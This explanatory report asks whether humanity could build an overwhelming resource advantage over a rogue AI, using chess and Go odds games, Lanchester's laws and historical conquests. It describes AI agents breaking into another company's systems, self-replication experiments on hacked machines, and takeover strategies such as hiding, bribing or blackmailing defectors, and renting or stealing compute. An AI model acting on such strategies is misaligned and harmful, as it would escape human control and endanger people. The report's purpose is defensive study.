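# Measures that could give humanity an overwhelming resource advantage over a rogue AI

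## What is a resource advantage over a rogue AI, and when is it overwhelming?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intend. Most research on the danger is about preventing it by building systems whose goals match those of the people who use them. A smaller body of work is about whether humans or the AI would win once an AI has gone rogue. The usual worry is that the AI would win, because it might be smarter than everyone trying to stop it.

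In the 2023 post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, described beating one of the strongest chess programs with the help of an extra queen. Titotal argued that humans would also have large advantages over a rogue AI if they caught it early, because it would still depend on them for electricity and servers and would face all the world's militaries together. AI theorists, titotal remarked, had explored in surprisingly little depth whether measures taken in advance could make humanity's resource advantage "overwhelming". The field is still young. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), the most relevant work on handling loss-of-control incidents appeared only within the preceding year.

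### Rogue AI and loss of control

An AI can go rogue without consciousness or ill will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a badly specified goal can produce dangerous behaviour by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, on cybersecurity problems. The agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. By September the term had reached the US Senate, in the title of the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), written evidence for that hearing, covers the break-in.

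Loss of control is more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has called the July episode a significant loss of control, but it did not meet this stricter definition because people regained control without extreme cost. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control in the stricter sense is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

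According to the report, losing control of an AI would require three things: an AI with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Resources mostly affect the third. They also affect whether regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible", since that depends on what people can use against the AI and what it has acquired by then.

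### The resources that count

The most obvious resource is compute, the computing power needed to train and run an AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Eight other resources also matter, and nearly all are useful to both sides.

| Resource | Use to a rogue AI | Use to its opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Running more copies, training successors | Running defensive AI, analysing the attack |
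| Energy | Powering the chips | Keeping society going; cutting the AI's supply |
| Networks | Reaching new machines, accounts and people | Monitoring, coordinating a response |
| Factories and robots | Repairs, new hardware, physical action | Repairs, replacement equipment, weapons |
| Money | Renting servers, paying people | Emergency spending |
| Human helpers | Hands, signatures, legal identities | Engineers, operators, police |
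| Armed force | Threats, defence of its machines | Seizing or destroying machines |
| Information | Software flaws, the defenders' plans | Where the copies run and what they are doing |
| Time | Copying, earning, hiding | Finding, deciding, acting |

Some resources convert easily into others, and money is the clearest case. Because cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) treats the ability to acquire it as virtually the same as the ability to acquire resources in general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites the billions that North Korea has taken through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that a rogue AI could do the same. It also says a capable AI might gain a foothold in the physical world by hacking humanoid robots made for warehouses and homes.

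Gruetzemacher identifies five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to function on a global scale, which he calls survival dependencies: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He orders them roughly by how much harm shutting each one down would do to people, with power the most dangerous to shut down. Some of them alone are enough for an AI to survive in one region. Defenders who firmly controlled one of the five everywhere could therefore stop an AI from operating worldwide, but a copy might still run somewhere on local machines and power.

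### The advantage as a ratio

Humanity owns vastly more of every resource in the table than any AI does, but much of it would be useless when needed. An army, for example, adds nothing if it does not know where its enemy is. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a resource matters only if people can use it in practice. To intervene, they write, people must be able to locate the dangerous process, observe what it does and isolate the machines concerned, and someone must have the authority to act. It also matters how far important functions depend on the AI, and whether an independent fallback can take over.

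Much of this takes time. One possible sequence, in their account, is to detect the problem, understand it, decide how to respond and then intervene, though an automatic limit can take effect at a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. The July break-in illustrates the delays. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI had engineers, money and a great many chips throughout, but for the eight days before it noticed, it had no reason to use any of them against its own agents.

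The resource advantage is therefore a ratio between usable amounts:

R(t) = H(t) / A(t)

Here H(t) is what humans can use against the AI by time t, and A(t) is what the AI can use by the same time. Each resource has its own ratio, since soldiers, chips and dollars have no common unit. Sienicki and Sienicki write a comparable expression for an AI's effective power as a function of its abilities, autonomy, resources, authority and coordination, and they also do not put it on a single scale.

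In a hypothetical example that counts only compute, the defenders own 1,000,000 AI chips. Within a day they can turn 2% of these, or 20,000, against the AI. The rest run services that cannot be interrupted or belong to firms that have not agreed to help. The AI starts with 1,000 chips and doubles that number every three days. At the start, the defenders lead by 1,000 to 1 in total chips but by 20 to 1 in chips they can use. If they notice the AI only on day nine, it has 8,000 chips and their usable lead has fallen to 2.5 to 1.

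There are three ways to do better:

1. Catch the AI earlier. On day three it has only 2,000 chips, and the lead is 10 to 1.
2. Deny it resources. If checks on who rents servers slow the doubling time from three days to nine, the AI has 2,000 chips on day nine, and the lead is again 10 to 1.
3. Make more human resources usable. If agreements signed in advance raise the usable share from 2% to 8%, the defenders have 80,000 chips against 8,000 on day nine, which is 10 to 1 once more.

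Each measure alone multiplies the ratio by four, but all three together raise it to about 63 to 1, less than the 160 to 1 they would give if their effects multiplied fully. Early detection and denial partly substitute for each other. When denial slows an AI's growth, the AI has gained little by day three or by day nine, so catching it early helps less. Readiness multiplies the combined effect of the other two.

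A rogue AI can improve its ratio of resources to the defenders' by damaging theirs as well as by growing its own. Disabling half of the defenders' usable chips would change the ratio as much as doubling the AI's own chips. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related argument that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A rogue AI that could never run a country might still destroy the means of stopping it, and counting only the AI's own resources would miss that danger.

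### When an advantage is overwhelming

An advantage is overwhelming when it is so large that the AI loses whatever strategy it chooses. More formally, let P(s, R) be the AI's chance of success using strategy s against an advantage R. The advantage is overwhelming if the maximum of P over all strategies available to the AI is close to zero. This is a much stronger condition than humanity being ahead, or even winning most of the time.

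We also need to define what it means for a rogue AI to lose. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from acting and spreading, from neutralisation, which removes the threat for good. A contained AI may still exist, perhaps as dormant copies on consumer devices, and if people lift the containment too soon, they face roughly the same threat again. A resource advantage is therefore of limited use if it ends long before neutralisation is complete.

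No single ratio makes an advantage overwhelming. In the example, a 63-to-1 advantage leaves the AI with about 1,260 chips. If that is enough to bring down a power grid, the advantage offers little protection, but if the AI needs 100,000 chips to do anything lasting, a smaller lead would be enough. titotal argues that at some level of imbalance the task must become too difficult for any intelligence, but concedes that a chess experiment provides very little evidence of where that level is. Having 30% more people would fall far short, since human generals have won battles while badly outnumbered.

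In replies to the LessWrong post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, readers argued that a clever opponent with few resources would avoid an open fight. It would hide, make alliances and gather strength in secret until the ratio of resources suited it. Another reader noted that real conflicts, unlike chess, don't require taking turns, so a fast AI might make a thousand moves for each human one. Both points seem right, and they mean that today's ratio alone should not reassure us. An overwhelming advantage has to hold against an AI that waits, so people must either find the AI while it waits or keep it from gathering strength unseen.

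But waiting is also risky for the AI. Gruetzemacher observes that a system that knows a newer model will replace it may take significant risks. He also describes how people can gain an overwhelming advantage without ever larger ratios, by using physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around to rule out some of the AI's strategies. For example, if a power station has a manual cut-off that software cannot override, the AI would have to fall back on less certain methods, such as persuading the operators.

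### Three situations and a five-part test

How much any of this helps depends on where the AI is when people discover it.

A confined AI runs only on its developer's machines. The developer controls every chip it uses, so the usable ratio is enormous once somebody notices that the AI has gone rogue, and the scarce resource is information. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the research group METR, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment" and whether they might try. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that keeps running by itself without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of that time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase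 substantially within months.

An AI that has spread has copies on many machines elsewhere. Running a trained AI takes only enough chips and a copy of its model weights, the file of numbers that makes it up. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an AI would need to earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies, and adapt to countermeasures to keep spreading by itself. Once it does all this reliably, shutting down servers no longer stops it, because other copies keep running. Gruetzemacher uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the short period between confinement and wide spread, when a capable AI has got out but still depends on machines that people can identify. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, skips this window because its copies are out from the day of release and no one can recall them.

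An entrenched AI is part of services that people depend on. This includes an AI that runs on its developer's own machines, if enough people rely on it. Gruetzemacher also counts wide distribution as entrenchment, but that creates a different problem, because a widely distributed AI is hard to find. An entrenched AI may be in a known data centre with a working off switch, and people may still hesitate to use the switch because hospitals or payments would stop too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a deployment that affect how severe the harm could be: how critical the systems around the AI are, what it has access to, and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud infrastructure, unlike a customer-service chatbot, may be able to create new computing resources for itself.

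These distinctions give five questions to ask about any proposed measure: which resource it would affect, by how much, how fast, what situation the AI would be in, and how the measure would burden or harm people.

titotal's own example will serve as a trial. It is hard, the post observes, to outthink a missile heading for a server farm at 800 km/h. The resource at stake is compute. Against an AI confined to that one building, the strike removes all of it; against an AI with equal copies in a thousand places, it removes a thousandth. The missile covers 400 km in half an hour, but that clock starts only after people have found the building and agreed to destroy it. The cost includes anyone inside and every other service that runs there. If the AI is entrenched, those services may be the very ones people cannot do without.

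Gruetzemacher suggests that the threshold for using a measure should be roughly the damage the measure itself would cause, so a drastic shutdown makes sense only against a comparably drastic threat. A country can therefore increase its usable resources without acquiring new ones. For example, if it stores food and backs up its power supply, a shutdown does less harm, so leaders can order one sooner, while the AI is still small.

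## How far can superior resources make up for lower intelligence?

A resource advantage can be overwhelming only if, past some point, extra intelligence no longer makes up for missing resources. Board games are a convenient place to look for that point because the pieces are easy to count and rating systems measure skill. Chess players also have an old custom called "odds", in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces so that both players have a chance.

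### What a queen is worth

titotal played such games against Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any human. Chess ratings follow the Elo system, in which a player rated R_A should on average score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

per game against a player rated R_B, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player scores ten points for every one the weaker player scores. titotal's own rating was about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish's was about 3549. The gap of 2,449 points gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million in an even game.

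Extra pieces changed this completely. The material lead in the table uses the standard values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

| titotal's extra material | Material lead | Games won | Rating that would score the same without odds | Worth in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 14% | about 2% | 2,870 | 1,770 |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% | 3,550 | 2,450 |
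| Queen | 30% | about 90% | 3,930 | 2,830 |

The last two columns come from running the Elo formula backwards. A 90% score means nine points for every one lost, and 400 × log₁₀(9) is 382. With the extra queen, titotal therefore performed like a player rated 382 points above Stockfish, or 3,931. Subtracting titotal's real rating of 1,100 leaves 2,831 points for the queen. (For the rook, titotal's post gives an equivalent rating of about 2750, which fits a win rate of 1% better than one of 2%.)

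These numbers are rough. titotal played only ten games with the extra queen and lost one. That result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 60% to 98%, which would make the queen worth between about 2,520 and 3,130 points. The Elo formula is also crude for such large gaps in skill, as titotal acknowledges.

To win, titotal avoided large blunders and swapped pieces whenever possible. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a 30% lead. Once both sides had swapped off their knights and bishops, the lead was 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

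The extra rook helped much less than the two bishops, although it is worth only one point less by the usual piece values. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By the time titotal's rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead. Like the idle chips in the earlier example of a rogue AI, the rook was a resource its owner could not use in time.

Using an advantage also takes skill. As a child, titotal often lost to a stronger parent who played without a queen. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength (around 2400) but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because young children lose pieces by accident all the time.

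### Programs that play to catch people out

Stockfish is a poor model of a clever underdog because it chooses the move that would work best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against such replies, so it has little reason to prefer a move that a human would probably answer wrongly. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between perfect play and exploiting an opponent's weaknesses. A player who chooses at random cannot be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock. To take advantage of that habit, the player has to favour paper and risk losing to scissors.

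Special versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, take this risk. Volunteers train them by having a neural network play without a piece against another network that imitates human play. Each network takes between 100,000 and 500,000 games, according to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The resulting programs avoid swaps, even when this makes their position objectively worse, and aim for unfamiliar arrangements of pawns. These habits make it harder to use the method that beat Stockfish.

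A good model of the opponent can matter more than additional thinking. Chess programs examine possible future positions, and an ordinary search gives more and more weight to the opponent's best replies as it continues. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed this so that after a small number of positions, the program fixes its estimate of how the opponent will reply, including mistakes, and keeps searching for its own best moves. Joshi then compared the two methods by having each play without a queen against a fixed opponent.

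| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, games won | Joshi's method, games won |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, extra computing eventually hurt the program's results, because the search found how a perfect opponent would refute the program's tricks, and the program stopped trying them. When both methods searched 20,000 positions with the same material, Joshi's method won more than three times as often as ordinary search.

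The programs have also done well against strong human players. On 29 November 2025, players at a chess club in Jerusalem played 31 slow games against Leela, each starting with an extra rook. The players' ratings ran from 1900 to 2463, and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed (a few minutes for the whole game) on a home computer. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

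The project's results and estimates suggest how good a human must be to score 50%:

| Handicap and speed | Program | Human rating for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Two bishops, casual games | Stockfish 14 | about 1100 |
| Queen, blitz | Leela | close to 2400 |
| Rook, slow games | Leela | about 2400 |
| Rook, blitz | Leela | about 2900 |
| Knight, slow games | Leela | about 2600 |

The queen row is based on 697,911 games that Leela had played without its queen by 6 December 2025. If Leela is roughly as strong as Stockfish in even games, its queen is worth about 1,150 rating points in blitz, compared with 2,830 in titotal's experiment. The Elo formula would give a player rated 1100 one chance in 1,800 against Leela without its queen.

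That comparison is partly unfair, since blitz favours computers. For rook odds, Leela Chess Zero estimates that the difference between blitz and slow chess is about 600 rating points. If the same holds for queen odds, a player would need a rating of about 1800 to score evenly in slow games, and a player rated 1100 would score just under 2%. With the same extra queen, titotal won 90% of games against Stockfish.

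Time is therefore also a resource. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that even Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost a blitz match to Leela by 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started each game without a rook. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize, by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so players had to keep their advantage through a long game while their clocks ran down. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute on the clock.

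### A human victory at Go

The evidence from Go is more encouraging. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the weaker player can begin with several stones already on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo, the strongest Go program, 2–1 with a two-stone head start. That advantage is worth roughly 18 points of territory, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need six stones.

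The first game shows how easily a large lead can be lost. Shin's estimated chance of winning had passed 99% when a mistake in one corner let KataGo win, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. In the second game he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to create complications. This served the same purpose as titotal's piece swaps. He won the third by focusing on territory and avoiding complicated fights.

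The time rules also helped Shin. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he thought, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A rogue AI would not stop thinking while a government considered its options. Shin had also spent months studying KataGo. People could prepare like this against a rogue AI only if they had access to it, or to something similar, before the conflict.

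Results against KataGo, like those against Stockfish, probably understate what a clever underdog can do. Shin called KataGo "too perfect" and said it takes no desperate risks when it is behind. In April 2026, professionals played another program, GreenSpot, with only five minutes each plus a few short extra periods. According to posters in the forum thread *Code Name* (2026), the humans lost one game on time with three stones, won one with four, won one of three with five, and won both games with six. This is weak evidence, because the professionals were anonymous and one commenter doubted how well they played, but it fits the pattern in chess that hurried humans need a larger head start.

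### Lanchester's laws

War is less constrained than a board game, but military theorists have also tried to model how numbers trade off against quality in combat. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of attrition. Let H and A be the numbers of fighting units on the human and AI sides, and let h and a be the effectiveness of each side's units, meaning the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units.

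In the first model, combat is a series of duels, as when swordsmen meet in a narrow pass and the rest wait their turn. Each duel costs the two sides units in a fixed proportion, so that

a(A₀ − A) = h(H₀ − H)

where A₀ and H₀ are the starting numbers. The sides are evenly matched when aA₀ = hH₀. This is the linear law.

In the second model, every unit can shoot at any enemy unit. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

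dA/dt = −hH and dH/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

a(A₀² − A²) = h(H₀² − H²)

The sides are now evenly matched when aA₀² = hH₀². This is the square law, and it favours numbers because a larger side both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units, each 100 times as effective as a human unit. Under the linear law, people need 100,000 units to match it, 100 times as many as the AI has. Under the square law they need 10,000, only 10 times as many, because the square root of 100 is 10.

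But those 10,000 have to fight together to force a draw. If they arrive in two waves of 5,000, the AI destroys both, with about 866 units left after the first wave and 707, or 71% of its original force, after the second. Countries that respond one after another could waste a large advantage in this way.

Both laws assume that effectiveness stays constant, that each side can reach the other, that everyone fights to the end for their own side, and that no reinforcements arrive. None of this is safe to assume about a rogue AI. A unit that cannot find its enemy has an effectiveness of zero, and an AI that can copy itself may gain units during the fight. Intelligence can also determine which law applies, because an outnumbered commander can choose to fight in a narrow pass, where most of the larger army has to wait.

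### Small forces that beat large ones

Two battles in the Anglo-Zulu War show how far real wars depart from these models. On 22 January 1879, about 20,000 Zulu warriors destroyed a force of some 1,800 British and allied troops at Isandlwana, whom they outnumbered by about 11 to 1. That afternoon and night, about 150 defenders with similar rifles held the nearby post of Rorke's Drift against 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus, who outnumbered them by at least 20 to 1. No single value for the effectiveness of a British soldier fits both results under either law. The defenders of Rorke's Drift fought behind barricades, whereas the troops at Isandlwana were spread out in the open.

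The Spanish conquests in the Americas look like the best precedent for a small, capable force overcoming a whole society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, while an Inca army of tens of thousands was camped nearby.

The Spaniards who conquered the Aztecs were not more intelligent than their opponents. They had steel weapons, horses and guns, but the Aztecs still drove Cortés's men out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of them. When he returned, fewer than 1,000 Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of local allies, especially the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. Smallpox had meanwhile killed a large part of the city's population, including an emperor. Most of the attackers in the final siege were Mexican, so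 it is misleading to say that a few hundred men defeated an empire.

Pizarro also benefited from divisions among the Incas, who had just fought a civil war, and several of the peoples they ruled soon sided with the Spaniards. His capture of Atahualpa paralysed the army outside, because it was loyal to a ruler who was now a hostage. The Incas' resources (H in the resource ratio) were enormous, but they could use almost none of them that day.

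An AI that could bribe, deceive or blackmail some of its opponents into helping it would gain far more than one that could only kill them, because each defector takes resources from the human side and adds them to the AI's. Suppose people have 100 units of some resource and an AI has 1. If the AI destroys 10 of the human units, the ratio falls from 100 to 1 to 90 to 1. If it instead wins over the people who control those 10 units, the ratio falls to 90 to 11, or about 8 to 1.

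Outnumbered sides also often lose, even with brilliant commanders. At Cannae in 216 BC, Hannibal surrounded and destroyed a Roman army well over one and a half times the size of his own, but Rome raised new armies, avoided another battle of that kind for years and eventually won the war. The famous conquests are also a biased sample, because failures are less well known. Fewer people have heard of Pánfilo de Narváez than of Cortés. About 300 of Narváez's men marched into Florida in 1528, and only four survivors of his expedition reached Mexico.

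History suggests that a small force can overcome odds of hundreds to one if it finds allies and its opponents are divided, taken by surprise or dependent on a single leader. It has a much harder time against an opponent that stays united and can replace its losses.

### Can intelligence always find another way?

Many people who worry about rogue AI think that such comparisons miss the point. titotal's post was partly a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity to a chess amateur facing a grandmaster and argued that it was pointless to go into how the amateur would lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a similar view about superintelligent AI. "We'd Lose", part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with such systems "a dicey affair".

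There are good reasons to distrust the analogy with chess. Both chess players see the whole board, and no piece can change sides or learn a new move, whereas real opponents can hide their moves, persuade people to defect and invent weapons nobody has planned for. titotal accepts that these differences favour the more intelligent side. An AI might also hide until it was confident of winning, as LessWrong readers pointed out.

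New technology worries us most because it could change how effective each unit is during the conflict. Under Lanchester's square law, if an AI made its units 100 times as effective, its opponents would need 10 times as many units to match it. But turning a design into a weapon requires obtaining materials, running experiments and building it, and each step takes time and may be visible. Research that needs only computers is harder to slow down, so an AI is likely to gain new software more quickly than new machines.

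titotal's reply to Miles is that some tasks stay too difficult at any level of intelligence. This is certainly true in simple cases. A careful child can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent whatever. In chess, a king on its own can never give checkmate. Outside games, tiny errors in measurement grow so fast that even a vastly better forecaster could not say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year. An AI's long plans would run into the same kind of uncertainty, particularly if they depended on many people behaving exactly as predicted.

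It is hard to tell which tasks are impossible. The rules of chess guarantee that a lone king cannot give checkmate, but people only believed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. That seemed obvious for decades, until the games in Jerusalem cast doubt on it. People who judge that an AI could not succeed may have a proof or a physical limit in mind, or they may just have failed to think of a way. A manual cut-off at a power station relies on a physical limit, but keeping the power off also depends on the operators.

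### What ratio would be enough?

This evidence does not establish how large a resource advantage humans would need. A 30% material lead was enough for an amateur against Stockfish, but most titled players with the same lead struggle against Leela in blitz. The difference is that Leela exploits human mistakes better. A resource ratio that worked against one AI is therefore at best a minimum against an AI that understands its opponents better.

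The resource ratios also differ greatly. Queen odds in chess give the opponent a material advantage of about 1.3 to 1, while a rogue AI caught early might face opponents with thousands of times its resources. This difference is the best reason for optimism, and nothing in the game results contradicts it. But nobody knows how an advantage in chess pieces translates into soldiers or data centres, so Leela's rating without a queen can't be used to estimate how many chips an AI would need to defeat a country.

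The evidence is more useful for showing how to get more out of a given advantage. Human players did better when they had more time, faced simpler positions and knew their opponent. An organisation can arrange all three in advance, for example by setting up an automatic pause that gives operators extra hours, reducing the number of systems an AI can reach, and rehearsing against the model it is about to deploy.

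Human skill can improve too. Park Jung-sang, a commentator and professional Go player, told The Korea Times that people would have struggled even with three extra stones if they hadn't trained with AI for ten years. titotal suggests that people might also win with the help of an AI that is less intelligent than the rogue one but easier to control. But the programs people play against keep improving as well. Kaufman reports that in December 2025 a new network made Leela about 50 rating points stronger at queen odds in tests against other programs. Any safety margin based on today's AI systems would need regular revision, as Leela's handicaps do.

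## What resources could a rogue AI gather, and how quickly?

A rogue AI begins with whatever its developer uses to run it, which is a great deal for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used chips equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s (an Nvidia chip researchers use as a common unit) and Anthropic about 1.19 million. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the two previous years.

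But the developer decides what runs on those chips. A rogue AI could use many of them for its own ends only if it took them from other work unnoticed, or if a large share of the copies went rogue together.

A rogue AI would also be fast and easy to copy. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few are needed to run it. The weights of the best open-weight models fill about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Each copy would do a year of human thinking in about a week.

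### How many copies could run at once?

Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argued that an AI would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because it could outnumber them. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the hardware that trained the first human-level AI could run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky took figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that training would need 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

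10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The same computing could therefore run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could look for ways to run on less of it.

That estimate described an imagined machine of about 2036, and the figures now available for real models give a smaller number. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to process each token (a word or part of one). A human working day corresponds to 240,000 tokens based on the speed of human thought, or as many as 8 million based on what GPT-5 uses on software tasks. A day's work therefore takes between 2.4 × 10¹⁶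 and 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Estimate | Computing counted | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | One training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, spread over a year | 300 million |
| Same method, recent figures | One training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over a year | 0.3 to 57 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used to run models | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) |
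| Epoch AI's ratio, all OpenAI's chips | 1.74 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 25 million |

The last two rows are more useful, because a rogue AI could run on all of its developer's chips, regardless of how many were used to train it. Even so, the estimates are extremely uncertain. If Epoch AI had assumed that a worker needs as much computing as a human brain, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, its estimate would have been about 100,000 workers instead of 7 million. The estimates also count workers only for the tasks that AI can do. Twenty-five million of them would be about 12 times the staff of the world's largest employer, but they couldn't do physical tasks such as changing a fuse.

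### The growth loop

METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model, which Barnett cites, is the usual starting point for analyzing how an AI might grow beyond its developer's machines. It covers AI systems that keep spreading without human help. METR had already split this ability into three steps in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023): making money, turning it into computing power, and installing and improving copies. METR deliberately left out escaping from the developer, because someone might steal or leak the weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind and other researchers described a similar process in 2023 as a loop, in which copies earn money that pays for more copies.

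A simple formula shows what the loop depends on. Let e be what each copy earns per day, c what it costs to run, k the upfront cost of adding a copy, and d the share of copies that defenders shut down each day. If the AI reinvests everything,

daily growth = (e − c)/k − d

Suppose each copy of a rogue AI earns $1,000 a day after expenses and a new copy costs $15,000 to set up. With no losses, the population grows by 6.7% a day and doubles in about 10 days. If defenders remove 5% of the copies a day, doubling takes about six weeks. If they remove 7%, the population shrinks. Defenders can therefore win without finding every copy if they keep removing them faster than the AI can pay for new ones.

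### Computing power, rented or stolen

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 simplified tests of individual skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 passed fewer than 5% of them, but by summer 2025 two models passed more than 60%. They did best at getting money and computing power and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

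By May 2026, installing a model on a hacked computer had become easier for AI agents. In an experiment by Palisade Research, agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, set up a working AI model there and start it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the earlier Opus 4. The Opus agents installed Qwen, an open-weight model, because they had no access to their own weights. A small version of Qwen copied itself in 33% of attempts, using a single chip.

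That version also hopped between machines in four countries, taking about 50 minutes per hop, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. A simulation based on the measured success rates produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or one doubling every 53 minutes. At that pace the copies would outnumber all the AI chips in the world in less than a day. The supply of poorly defended machines with powerful enough chips, which the simulation assumed to be unlimited, would run out first. Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit. They had also told the agents which computers to attack.

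An AI that rents chips doesn't have to break in, but it has to pass for a customer and pay. It also has to compete with everyone else who wants chips, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Karnofsky raises the possibility that keeping human-level AI on a tiny share of the world's chips as a precaution would leave what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", since one escaped copy could rent or seize the other chips. Restricting how many AIs run helps much less if nobody monitors the spare chips.

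### Money

An AI could in principle get rich without revealing its identity. AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions in a way that didn't require being human. But spending a fortune in secret is harder than making one. The coins attributed to Nakamoto have sat untouched for years, and many people watch for any movement.

Competition from law-abiding AI would reduce what a rogue AI could earn from honest work, which makes theft and fraud more attractive to it. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 could do a software task for $1 to $10 that takes an engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100. A rogue copy that passed for a human freelancer could keep most of the fee. But its clients can buy the same work from an AI company at the lower price, and the cost of AI keeps falling.

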